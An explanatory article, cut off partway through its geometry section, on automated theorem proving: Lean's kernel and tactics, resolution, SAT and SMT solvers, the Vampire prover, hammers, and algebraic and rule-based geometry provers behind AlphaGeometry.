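# Automated theorem proving, AlphaGeometry, and whether proof systems become central to AI

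## What a formal proof is and how a computer checks it

Automated theorem proving uses computers to find and check mathematical proofs. The field grew out of mathematical logic and for most of its history had little to do with AI that learns from data, but the two are now used together. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, combines a trained neural network with a program that reasons by fixed rules. Language models now write long proofs that a separate program checks step by step. Whether advanced AI will come to rely on such checkers depends partly on what they can do, starting with what they accept as a proof.

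### Formal and informal proofs

Nearly every proof in a textbook or journal is informal, meaning that it is written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. The author leaves out steps that a trained reader can supply, and writes "clearly" or "by a standard argument" where the details would be tedious. This usually saves time, but it sometimes hides a gap. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, give a small example from system identification, the branch of engineering that fits mathematical models to measured signals. A lemma in a well-known 1999 textbook by Ljung concerns recovering a noise signal after a filter has altered it, and its proof swaps the order of summation in an infinite double sum. When they rewrote the proof for a computer, they had to justify the swap and found that it needs a condition the lemma does not state. The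 lemma holds as written for bounded noise. For the noise that the book assumes, it holds with probability one but not in every case, and they construct a counterexample.

A formal proof is written in an exact logical language so that a program can check every step. The language has a fixed set of symbols and a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are statements. A proof system adds axioms, which a proof may use without argument, and rules of inference, which allow new statements to be derived from earlier ones. The best-known rule, modus ponens, allows a proof to conclude "q" from "if p then q" and "p". In the simplest systems, a formal proof is a finite list of statements that ends with the theorem, where each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules.

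The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory do this exhaustive checking by hand, but that people leave it to software because there are so many steps. Requiring proofs to be formal lengthens them more than it limits what can be proved. According to Lean's official textbook, twentieth-century logic showed that most if not all conventional proof methods reduce to a small set of axioms and rules.

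### One theorem in Lean, from statement to kernel

Lean is a proof assistant, which means software in which people or programs write formal proofs and have the computer check them. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and it is now the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. A short theorem from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the same textbook, shows all the working parts. The remarks after the double dashes are for human readers, and Lean ignores them:

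```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by  -- statement ends here
  apply And.intro  -- leaves two goals: p, and q ∧ p
  exact hp         -- closes the goal p
  apply And.intro  -- splits q ∧ p into q and p
  exact hq         -- closes the goal q
  exact hp         -- closes the remaining p
```

The top line is the statement. The letters `p` and `q` stand for any two propositions, and `hp` and `hq` are labels for the assumptions that `p` holds and that `q` holds. The claim comes after the last single colon. The symbol `∧` means "and", and Lean groups the expression to the right, as `p ∧ (q ∧ p)`. So the theorem is that if `p` holds and `q` holds, then `p` and `q` and `p` hold, which an informal proof would simply call obvious.

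The word `by` opens a list of tactics. A tactic is a command that changes the current proof state, and the proof state consists of the hypotheses available and the goals still to be proved. Before the first tactic runs, the state looks like this, with the hypotheses to the left of the symbol `⊢` and the goal to its right:

```
p : Prop, q : Prop, hp : p, hq : q ⊢ p ∧ q ∧ p
```

The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements into a proof of their conjunction. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule backwards, replacing the goal `p ∧ (q ∧ p)` with two simpler goals, `p` and `q ∧ p`. The tactic `exact hp` closes the goal `p` because `hp` is a proof of `p`. A second `apply And.intro` splits `q ∧ p` into `q` and `p`, and the last two lines close those, leaving no goals.

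The kernel never sees this list of commands. While the tactics run they build a proof term, a single expression in Lean's logic that records the whole argument, and each open goal corresponds to a part of the expression that is still missing. On the command `#print`, Lean displays the finished term for this theorem:

```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩
```

Lean checks proofs using dependent type theory, the logic it is built on. Programmers know types as labels, such as "whole number" or "text", that stop a program from adding a number to a name. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. A proof of "if `p` then `q`" is a function that turns any proof of `p` into a proof of `q`, so modus ponens is applying that function to a proof of `p`. To check a proof, a program works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement.

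That job belongs to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof. Here it starts from `hp`, which has type `p`, and `hq`, which has type `q`. The inner pair `⟨hq, hp⟩` therefore has type `q ∧ p`, and pairing `hp` with it gives a term of type `p ∧ (q ∧ p)`. The prefix `fun p q hp hq =>` turns the assumptions into inputs, so the full term has the type "for all propositions `p` and `q`, if `p`, then if `q`, then `p ∧ q ∧ p`". This matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts the term. If the inner pair were `⟨hp, hq⟩`, its type would be `p ∧ q` instead of `q ∧ p`, and the kernel would reject the term, even though a human reader would accept it.

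Tactics can be large, intricate programs, and they can contain mistakes. Because they only propose a term that the kernel then checks, the worst result of a faulty tactic is, in the words of Lean's reference manual, "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof." A user therefore doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the tactics. Mejari and colleagues point out that the user doesn't need to trust an AI system that produced a proof either, only the kernel and the match between the formal statement and the intended claim. According to Lean's manual, the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone had in mind. A bug in the kernel could also cause it to accept a false theorem, which is one reason to run several independent checkers. The guide *What is the kernel?* describes writing one as more than an afternoon project but achievable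 for "citizen scientists".

In practice, proofs build on results that have already been proved, rather than starting from bare axioms. To prove that 0 < 1 − ρ whenever ρ < 1, Mejari and colleagues need two tactics. The first uses a known lemma, `sub_pos` (0 < a − b exactly when b < a), to rewrite the goal as ρ < 1, and the second closes the goal with the hypothesis. The lemma comes from Mathlib, the shared, human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems for Lean, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. As of August 2026, Mathlib had 285,000 theorems, 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept new material (Rothgang, 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). It covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics, but only selected research topics (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). In a thinly covered area, people may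 have to write the definitions before they can begin a proof.

### Why checking is mechanical and finding is hard

Checking formal proofs is much faster than writing them. In the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of checking programs, Lean's official kernel checks all of the Mathlib library in 33.7 minutes, and the fastest independent checker takes 63 seconds. The library is 112.1 million lines long in the format the checkers read. Hundreds of people have been writing it since 2017, and they had informal proofs to work from for most of it.

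A checker is given each step and only has to test whether a rule permits it. Someone looking for a proof has to decide which rule to use, which of several hundred thousand known theorems might help, and whether the argument needs an intermediate statement that does not appear in the goal. Each choice creates further choices, most of which do not lead to a proof.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes a mechanical way to search for proofs in first-order logic, which is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists", where the last two range over objects such as numbers or points. The symbols of the language are first numbered. At stage n, a computer lists every string of n symbols that uses only the first n symbols, and checks whether any of these strings is a proof of the target statement. Every possible proof appears at some stage, but stage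 n involves nⁿ strings. Stage 10 has ten billion strings and stage 20 has about 10²⁶, and twenty symbols are too few to prove anything interesting.

The method also has a limitation that faster computers cannot remove. A first-order sentence is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its non-logical vocabulary. Gödel showed that every valid sentence has a proof, so the search eventually finds one. If the sentence is not valid, the search runs forever, and an observer can never tell whether it is hopeless or just needs another hour. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an algorithm that would always determine whether a given sentence is valid. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such algorithm exists.

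One way to prove their result starts with the question of whether a program halts. Suppose some procedure H could always determine whether a given algorithm halts on a given input. List all algorithms that take a whole number as input: A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. Define a new algorithm D that, on input n, uses H to find out whether Aₙ halts on n. If Aₙ does not halt, D outputs 0. If it does, D runs Aₙ on n and outputs the result plus 1. D is an algorithm that always halts, so it is on the list, say as Aₖ. On input k, its output must then equal its own output plus 1, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. For any program, one can write a first-order sentence that is valid exactly when the program halts, so a general test for validity would give a general test for halting.

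Searching for a counterexample alongside the proof does not get around this, because some sentences fail only in infinite structures, and no program can go through all of those. Lean's logic can express more than first-order logic and has the same limitation. Church and Turing ruled out a single method that settles every case. Restricted classes of problems can still have such a method, and the theorem does not rule out a program that is very good at the statements mathematicians care about.

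### Checkers, assistants and automated provers

A proof checker, such as Lean's kernel, takes a statement and a finished proof and accepts or rejects the proof. A proof assistant is the larger environment around a checker, with a language for definitions, a library, tactics and an editor that displays the proof state. Besides Lean, the main ones include Rocq (called Coq until recently), Isabelle, HOL Light, Metamath and Mizar. An automated theorem prover receives only the statement and must search for the proof itself. According to Lean's textbook, such programs aim for power and efficiency, often at the expense of guaranteed soundness, the property that a system accepts no proof of a false statement.

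The categories overlap. Many tactics are small automated provers. For example, `linarith` finishes goals that follow from linear equations and inequalities, and it proves 0 < 1 − ρ in one step. Lean is neither an AI nor an automatic prover for first-order logic, as Rothgang explains, but its tactics can call automatic provers and people can build AI on top of it. Hales, like many mathematicians, also uses "theorem prover" and "proof assistant" interchangeably.

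### Language models, reinforcement learning and olympiad scores

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes by repeatedly predicting a small piece of text and adding it to the passage. This process does not guarantee that a fluent proof is correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a loop in which a model works with a proof assistant. The model receives a proof state and produces a tactic or a proof term, and the checker determines whether the proof has moved forward.

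Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model makes many attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), a proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The method also scores individual tactics, because a tactic that runs without error is a sound step even if the whole proof fails.

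The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the yearly world competition for secondary-school students, and AI developers use it as a test. Contestants get six problems over two days, each worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. About half of them win a medal and about a twelfth win gold, though the cut-offs change from year to year. Human graders give partial credit for substantial progress on a problem. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so an AI system that submits formal proofs will generally score seven or zero on each problem.

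## How programs search for proofs without learning

A search that lists every string of symbols spends almost all its time on strings that prove nothing. Classical provers, developed from the 1960s onward, derive only statements that follow from what they already have, and use the goal to narrow down what to derive. They don't learn from data. Many of Lean's tactics run the same algorithms.

### Resolution

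To prove a goal, most of these programs add its negation to the premises and search for a contradiction. If they find one, the premises and the negated goal cannot all be true, so the goal follows from the premises.

The program first rewrites everything as clauses. A clause joins simple statements, or their negations, with "or" (written `∨`). For example, `¬p ∨ q` means "not p, or q", which is the same as "if p then q". A variable in a clause stands for every object, so "for all" needs no symbol. If a premise is that some object exists, the program gives that object a new name.

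The resolution rule, which John Alan Robinson published in 1965, combines two clauses when one contains a statement and the other contains its negation. From `p ∨ q` and `¬p ∨ r` it derives `q ∨ r`, because `q` must hold if `p` is false and `r` must hold if `p` is true. When the clauses contain variables, the statement in one may not exactly match the statement negated in the other, so a procedure called unification looks for the most general way to fill in the variables that makes the two statements identical.

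Suppose the goal is that 3 divides 60, and the premises are that 3 divides 12, that 12 divides 60 and that divisibility is transitive. With `D(x,y)` for "x divides y", the whole proof is:

```
1. ¬D(x,y) ∨ ¬D(y,z) ∨ D(x,z)   premise: divisibility is transitive
2. D(3,12)                      premise
3. D(12,60)                     premise
4. ¬D(3,60)                     negation of the goal
5. ¬D(3,y) ∨ ¬D(y,60)           from 1 and 4, with x = 3 and z = 60
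6. ¬D(12,60)                    from 5 and 2, with y = 12
7. (empty clause)               from 6 and 3
```

Line 5 means that no number is both a multiple of 3 and a divisor of 60. Unifying `D(3,y)` with `D(3,12)` fills in 12 for `y`, so the program finds the intermediate number by matching rather than guessing. The empty clause cannot be true, so it is a contradiction. With an additional rule that merges duplicate statements inside a clause, resolution eventually reaches the empty clause whenever the starting clauses contradict each other, but this can take a very long time.

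### SAT solvers and a 200-terabyte proof

Some problems involve only a fixed number of statements that are each true or false. A SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") determines whether any assignment of true and false makes every clause hold. With n statements there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. Modern solvers make guesses, work out what the guesses force, and record a new clause each time they fail. Take these four clauses:

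```
¬c ∨ d
¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ e
¬d ∨ ¬e
b ∨ d
```

Suppose the solver guesses that `a` is true, then `b`, then `c`. The first two guesses force nothing. Once `c` is true, the clause `¬c ∨ d` can hold only if `d` is true, and `¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ e` can hold only if `e` is true. Inferring these forced values is called unit propagation. The clause `¬d ∨ ¬e` is now false, which is a conflict.

The solver traces the conflict back by resolution. Combining `¬d ∨ ¬e` with `¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ e` gives `¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d`, and combining that with `¬c ∨ d` gives `¬a ∨ ¬c`. The solver adds this learned clause to the list. The clause does not contain `b`, so the guess about `b` had no part in the failure. The solver jumps back past `c` and `b`, keeps `a`, and uses the learned clause to set `c` to false. Guessing that `d` is true then forces `e` to be false, and all four clauses hold. A solver that only undid its latest guess could run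 into the same conflict again after changing `b`.

Anyone can check a "satisfiable" answer by plugging the assignment into the formula. For an "unsatisfiable" answer, the learned clauses, ending in the empty clause, serve as a proof. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires main-track entrants to supply certificates for both kinds of answer.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used this method in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* to answer an open question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize. The question was whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two sets so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c². The paper's encoding has one true-or-false variable per number, recording which set the number is in, and two clauses per triple, which stop all three numbers from being in the same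 set. The numbers up to 7824 can be divided this way, but the numbers up to 7825 cannot, so the answer is no.

Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million subproblems and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days, or 35,000 hours of processor time. They had expected the standard rule for choosing splits to require about 300,000 hours. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can regenerate it, and checking it took another 16,000 hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, which used a checker that had been proved correct and took 2,608 days of processor time. Neither check covers the translation of the question into clauses, which Heule and colleagues did with 19 lines of code that a person can read.

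The last step of the proof is easy to follow. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7824, 5180 and 5865 are in one set and 625 and 7800 are in the other. Since 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² both equal 7825², adding 7825 to either set would complete a Pythagorean triple. But the fact that those pairs are always split this way came from a computer search, and Heule and colleagues left open whether the theorem has a proof that a person could read.

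### Adding arithmetic

A SAT solver treats "x ≤ 1" as a label and has no rules for numbers. SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers combine a SAT solver with separate procedures for arithmetic, equality and other subjects. Suppose x and y are whole numbers, the premises are x + y ≥ 3 and x ≤ 1, and the goal is to prove y ≥ 2. The solver assumes the goal is false, which means y ≤ 1. The SAT part finds no conflict in marking all three statements true. The arithmetic part adds x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 to get x + y ≤ 2, which contradicts x + y ≥ 3, so it sends back a clause saying that the three statements can't all be true. The SAT part then has no possible assignment left, which proves the goal.

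General laws are harder, because the solver has to choose which cases to apply them to. The usual method, E-matching, looks for terms that fit a law's pattern, including terms that fit only after replacing equals with equals. If a law states that f(g(x)) = x for every x, and the problem contains f(a) together with a = g(c), then f(a) fits the pattern and the solver adds the case f(g(c)) = c. E-matching can add far more cases than a proof needs. De Moura (2026) notes in *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean* that users of Z3, an SMT solver he co-wrote, proudly report runs that applied laws millions of times, when the proof needed only a handful of those cases.

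### Saturation provers

Provers such as Vampire and E target problems full of general laws and equations. They work by saturation, which means deriving consequences until they reach a contradiction or have nothing new to derive. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes three sets of clauses. New clauses have just been derived, passive clauses have survived simplification and are waiting to be used, and active clauses have already taken part in inferences. At each step, the prover moves one passive clause to the active set and combines it with the clauses there. It usually picks a short clause, because a contradiction takes the form of the empty clause, the shortest possible, but it regularly picks an old one so that no clause waits forever.

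A program that uses the equation a = b in both directions can loop forever, replacing a with b and then b with a. To prevent this, Vampire and E rank all terms and replace larger ones with smaller ones. In an example from *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026), the prover has b = a and h(b,a,b) ≠ h(a,b,a). Replacing every b with a gives h(a,a,a) ≠ h(a,a,a), which is a contradiction. The general rule for rewriting inside clauses is called superposition.

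Deleting redundant clauses matters as much as deriving new ones. If the prover has P(x) for all x, it can delete P(7) ∨ Q, which adds nothing. Hajdu, Kovács and Voronkov (2025), in *Partial Redundancy in Saturation*, broadened the test for which clauses and inferences are redundant, and Vampire then solved 24 problems from TPTP, a standard collection, that no prover had solved before. Settings that help on one problem can hurt on another, so Vampire normally runs a schedule of many different strategies. It is currently the strongest prover of its kind. In 2025 it became the first to win all eight divisions of CASC, the field's annual competition (CIIRC CTU, *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship*, 2025), and in 2026 it won every theorem-proving category (FORSYTE, *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026*,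 2026).

The best-known early success of this kind of search is the Robbins conjecture. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether all its laws follow from three equations. Two of them allow the reordering and regrouping of a sum, and the third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + behaves like "or" and n like "not". Steve Winker had shown that it would be enough to prove that some c and d satisfy n(c + d) = n(c). William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory gave this goal to EQP, his prover for equations, and McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, announced the proof. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, it took fourteen searches of several days each, about five weeks of processor time, and the successful one used about eight days. McCune varied the limit on the length of equations and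 the strategy for choosing the next one. One of his shortcuts could have blocked every route to a proof, but it made the search manageable. The proof that came out has about fifteen steps, so here, unlike with the Pythagorean triples, the hard part was finding the argument and a person can check it.

### Hammers and Lean's own automation

These provers have simpler logics than Lean or Isabelle, and they slow down badly when given a whole library. A hammer connects them to a proof assistant. It selects library facts that look relevant, translates them and the goal for the prover, and rebuilds any proof it gets back so that the proof assistant's kernel can check it. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which dates from 2006, the first and still the most successful hammer.

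MePo, one of Sledgehammer's methods for selecting facts, involves no learning. It picks facts that share symbols with the goal, giving more weight to rare symbols, and then facts that share symbols with those already picked. Translation into a solver's logic is harder for Lean, whose own logic treats functions as objects that can be passed around. The Lean tool *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) gives each such function a name in the solver's logic and adds an equation describing what the function returns.

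LeanHammer, built by Zhu and colleagues, rebuilds a proof by keeping only the list of facts that the external prover used. A weaker prover written in Lean then searches for a new proof from that short list. Vampire-Hammer, a newer tool, turns each step of Vampire's proof into a small Lean lemma and joins the lemmas together. Vampire has around 200 inference rules, according to *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026), so this translation takes some engineering.

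Zhu and colleagues tested LeanHammer on 500 Mathlib theorems with several ways of selecting facts:

| Facts supplied to LeanHammer | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9% |
| Chosen by MePo, without learning | 27.5% |
| Chosen by a trained neural network | 33.3% |
| Those in the human-written proof | 43.0% |

Better selection of facts helps, but more than half the theorems remained unproved even when the provers were given the right ones. Some used features of Lean's logic that the translation could not handle, and others needed induction or arithmetic that the provers lacked.

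Newer tools do better. In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) ran six tools on 196,083 Mathlib theorems, giving them the facts used in the original proofs and ten seconds per attempt. Vampire-Hammer proved 96,289 theorems (49%), including 21,158 that no other tool proved. Together, the six tools proved 124,854 (64%). These rates would be lower on new problems, where nobody can supply the facts from a finished proof. The tools could also use earlier lemmas from the library, which sometimes included an equivalent of the theorem.

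Success rates are higher in software verification, where a tool breaks the claim that a program is correct into many small logical statements. He and colleagues tested crush on 754 such statements, some of them their own, and report that it settled 709 and rebuilt 693 of the proofs for Lean's kernel to check. `grind`, a tactic that ships with Lean, proved 641 of the 754.

The Lean tactic `grind` came out in August 2025 and works much like an SMT solver. It assumes the opposite of the goal, collects facts, merges terms it finds equal, and splits into cases when it gets stuck. By February 2026 Mathlib used it about 3,400 times, and de Moura puts the average reduction in lines of code at 28%. Another tactic, `bv_decide`, handles goals about the fixed-width binary numbers inside processors. It translates them into clauses and calls a SAT solver, and Lean then verifies the solver's certificate.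 According to de Moura's *The State of Lean* (2026), `bv_decide` solves 96% of such problems in a standard collection, against 99% for the best specialized solver.

Mathematicians also use external provers directly. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration that worked out which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others, ran several provers and reconstructed their proofs in Lean. De Moura, who has an obvious stake, expects these methods to remain in use even when AI is capable. He compares using AI for routine algebra to using it to multiply big numbers, and thinks AI will choose the lemmas and the overall strategy while procedures like these prove the remaining goals. That seems right for problems within a procedure's range, which it can solve reliably and with little compute.

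### Why search fails

The main obstacle is combinatorial explosion. Suppose a prover starts with ten clauses and every pair yields one new clause. It has 55 clauses after one round, 1,495 after two, about 1.1 million after three and more than 600 billion after four. In practice, most pairs yield nothing and provers delete many of the new clauses, but the number still tends to grow much too fast for computers to keep up.

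Extra hardware helps surprisingly little. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that one solver at the 2026 SAT Competition settled 300 problems using 32 cores for 1,000 seconds per problem. With 800 cores for 200 seconds per problem, which is five times as much processor time, it settled 301. Choosing better steps can help more, and neural networks now guide some provers, but this is also difficult. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) trained four models to predict which case split `grind` should make, and the models did no better than random choice.

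Some obvious facts have no short proof under the rules a program uses. For example, n + 1 pigeons obviously cannot fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. Lean's reference manual lists large versions of this puzzle among the goals that overwhelm `grind`. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any resolution proof of it grows exponentially with n, so no strategy for choosing resolution steps can make the proof short. Stephen Cook had already found much shorter proofs in 1976 by adding a rule that allows new variables as abbreviations, such as x for "a and b". The difficulty then is choosing which of the endless possible abbreviations to introduce.

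The same difficulty appears throughout mathematics, because many proofs need a term that occurs nowhere in the problem. One example is the theorem that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. The usual proof uses n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. This number has a prime factor p. If p were no larger than n, it would divide n! and therefore also divide 1, which is impossible, so p must be larger than n.

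Neither the factorial nor the sum n! + 1 appears in the theorem. In a formal proof on Lean's home page, a person defined the factorial and supplied `n ! + 1`, and `grind` did routine work such as showing that this number is greater than 1. In the divisibility example, unification could find 12 because another clause contained it, but no clause here contains n! + 1. A prover that already had the factorial could eventually build this term, but it could also build n + 1, n·n + 1, (n + n)! and infinitely many others, and the fact that numbers above 1 have prime factors applies to nearly all of them. Without a definition of the factorial, the prover would have to construct one first.

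Classical provers can invent some intermediate statements. A proof by induction often needs one that is more general than the goal, and Vampire produces candidates by generalizing statements it already has. Bártek and colleagues report that Vampire handles hundreds of thousands of induction formulas in a single search. It immediately proves, for instance, that adding up two lists separately gives the same total as joining them and adding up the result. But its candidates are variations on formulas the search has already reached, and n! + 1 is not a variation on anything in the theorem about primes. In geometry, the missing term is often a point that is not in the diagram.

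## How geometry can be proved by algebra or by deduction rules

Plane geometry was one of the first subjects people tried to automate. In 1959 Herbert Gelernter of IBM described a program that proved school theorems by working backwards from the goal. It listed statements that would imply the goal, then statements that would imply those, and so on. It checked each statement against a diagram stored as coordinates and dropped any that were false there. A prover for general logic usually has no such test and can spend hours trying to prove something false.

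Geometry is also one of the restricted classes of problems that a single method can settle. In 1948 Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides whether any statement of elementary geometry is true, meaning geometry that reduces to polynomial equations and inequalities between coordinates. It was much too slow to use, but narrower and faster algebraic methods followed in the 1970s. According to *Towards a geometry deductive database prover* (Baeta and Quaresma, 2023), programs in Gelernter's style, which imitate schoolbook proofs, made little progress in the meantime because they were narrow and inefficient. The approach later recovered, and AlphaGeometry descends from it.

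### Turning a theorem into polynomials

The mathematician Wu Wen-tsün found the best-known algebraic method in 1977. Elias (2006), in *Automated Geometric Theorem Proving*, applies it to the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other. Put one corner A at (0, 0), its neighbours B and C at (a, 0) and (b, c), and the opposite corner D at (p, q). The diagonals AD and BC cross at O = (s, t). The numbers a, b and c are free, and they determine p, q, s and t. The hypotheses become four equations:

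```
q − c = 0                     CD is parallel to AB
(p − a)c − qb = 0             BD is parallel to AC
tp − sc = 0                   O is on AD (using q = c)
t(b − a) − (s − a)c = 0       O is on BC
```

The conclusion that O is equally far from A and D becomes p² − 2ps − 2qt + q² = 0. The other diagonal gives a similar equation.

Wu's method first rewrites the hypotheses so that each equation brings in only one new dependent coordinate. For the parallelogram, Elias's program produces these, shown here in factored form:

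```
c(p − a − b) = 0
q − c = 0
ac²(2s − a − b) = 0
ac³(a + b)(2t − c) = 0
```

The program then uses them, from the bottom up, to remove the dependent coordinates from the conclusion:

```
p² − 2ps − 2qt + q²           the conclusion
p² − 2ps − cq + q²            t removed
p² − (a + b)p − cq + q²       s removed
p² − (a + b)p                 q removed
0                             p removed
```

To avoid fractions, the program multiplies by the factors outside the brackets instead of dividing by them, and the listing leaves these factors out. A final remainder of 0 means that the conclusion follows. The same steps yield an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out the right-hand side:

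p² − 2ps − 2qt + q² = p(p − a − b) + q(q − c) − p(2s − a − b) − q(2t − c)

Every bracket on the right is zero, so the left side is zero too.

This assumes that the factors outside the brackets are not zero. If c = 0, all the points are on one line, and if a = 0, then A and B are the same point, so neither case is a real parallelogram. But when a + b = 0, D is directly above or below A, and the theorem still holds. The method requires a + b to be nonzero only because it multiplied by a + b along the way.

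Gröbner bases are another way to simplify a system of polynomial equations, and they allow a proof by contradiction. If g is the polynomial in the conclusion, the program adds a variable y and the equation 1 − yg = 0, which has a solution only where g is not zero. If the enlarged system has no solutions, its Gröbner basis is the number 1 and the theorem is proved. Elias found that this test fails on the parallelogram because the hypotheses have unintended solutions. For example, if A, B, C and D are on a number line at 0, 1, 2 and 5, with O at 1, all four hypothesis equations hold, but O is 1 away from A and 4 away from D. The test works once someone excludes such cases, whereas Wu's method produces its own list of exceptions.

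### What the algebra gains and loses

*Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that Wu's method can handle any problem whose hypotheses and conclusion are algebraic equations, including problems in three or more dimensions. For these problems it is a decision procedure, meaning that with enough time and memory it determines whether the conclusion holds outside the degenerate cases. The method allows coordinates to be complex numbers, so it can fail to prove a theorem that holds only for real ones.

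Equations also cannot directly express that a point is between two others or on a particular side of a line. Elias gives the example of a triangle with an equilateral triangle built outward on each side. The lines from each corner of the original triangle to the far corner of the opposite equilateral triangle all meet at one point. A direct translation fails because the equations also allow an equilateral triangle to be built inward, and then the three lines need not meet at one point. Elias fixes this by adding an equation about distances. He considers translation in general much harder than the proof and says it usually needs a person.

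The polynomials can also become enormous. Even the starting equations for Pascal's theorem, which is about six points on a circle, involve eleven dependent coordinates. When Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method on olympiad problems, it solved all but one of its successes in under five seconds each. On the problems it failed to solve, it used up the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory within five minutes. The proofs are hard to learn from. The identity for the parallelogram is short enough to check by hand, but it contains no triangles or angles, and for harder theorems the polynomials are too long to follow.

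### A database of facts about a diagram

In 2000 Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang published a method that keeps the language of school geometry. Their deductive database stores facts about a diagram and applies rules of the form "if these relations hold, so does this one".

AlphaGeometry uses a version of this method with only nine kinds of statement, listed in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). They cover segments of equal length, parallel or perpendicular lines, points on one line or one circle, equal angles or ratios, and angles or ratios with a given value. This rules out many problems, such as geometric inequalities. But *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AlphaGeometry, reported that describing most olympiad geometry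 in Lean still required a lot of groundwork.

The program keeps a list of new facts and a list of old ones. It takes a new fact and applies every rule that fits it, drawing on old facts when a rule needs more than one. It adds any result that is on neither list to the new list, then moves the fact it started from to the old list. When the new list is empty, the program has found everything it can deduce with the rules, and it checks whether the goal is among the old facts.

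Saturation provers such as Vampire work in a similar way but may keep deriving new clauses forever. The geometry program always stops because its rules only relate points already in the diagram, so it can derive only a finite number of statements. With ten points, for example, there are 120 sets of three that might lie on one line.

Take the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at one point. Let the altitudes from B and C meet the opposite sides at E and F, and let them cross at H. The goal is then to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC. Two rules do most of the work:

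- If the lines from E to two points make the same angle as the lines from F to those points, all four points are on one circle.
- If four points are on one circle, the lines from any two of them to the other two make equal angles.

Angles BEC and BFC are right angles, so B, C, E and F lie on one circle. Angles AEH and AFH are also right angles, so A, H, E and F lie on another. By the second rule, the first circle makes the angle from EF to CF equal to the angle from BE to BC, and the second makes it equal to the angle from AC to AH. The remaining step is to combine these equalities with the fact that BE is perpendicular to AC.

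A person can follow each of these steps, which is the main advantage over Wu's method, but the deductive database is not a decision procedure. If it finishes without deriving the goal, the goal may be false or the rules may be too weak. Baeta and Quaresma found that the rules published in 2000 could not prove some of the examples supplied with Java Geometry Expert, a program by the method's inventors that uses a different list of rules. One missing rule is that if F is equally far from D and E, and G is the midpoint of DE, then FG is perpendicular to DE, provided that F, G and D are not on one line.

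Programs check conditions like the last one numerically, as Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. The programs give every point coordinates and test whether the conditions hold in that diagram, much as Gelernter's program did. The resulting proof covers only diagrams where the same conditions hold. AlphaGeometry2, the successor to AlphaGeometry, includes these conditions in its proofs.

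### Angles, ratios and distances as linear equations

The last step of the altitude proof only requires adding and subtracting angles, but a fixed list of rules handles this badly, because a proof may need to combine any number of equalities. Trinh and colleagues therefore added a second component, which they call algebraic reasoning. It treats each angle as a difference between the directions of two lines. If s(AB) is the angle between the line AB and the horizontal, the facts from the altitude example become:

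```
s(BC) − s(BE) = s(CF) − s(EF)       from the first circle
s(AH) − s(AC) = s(CF) − s(EF)       from the second circle
s(BE) − s(AC) = 90°                 BE is perpendicular to AC
```

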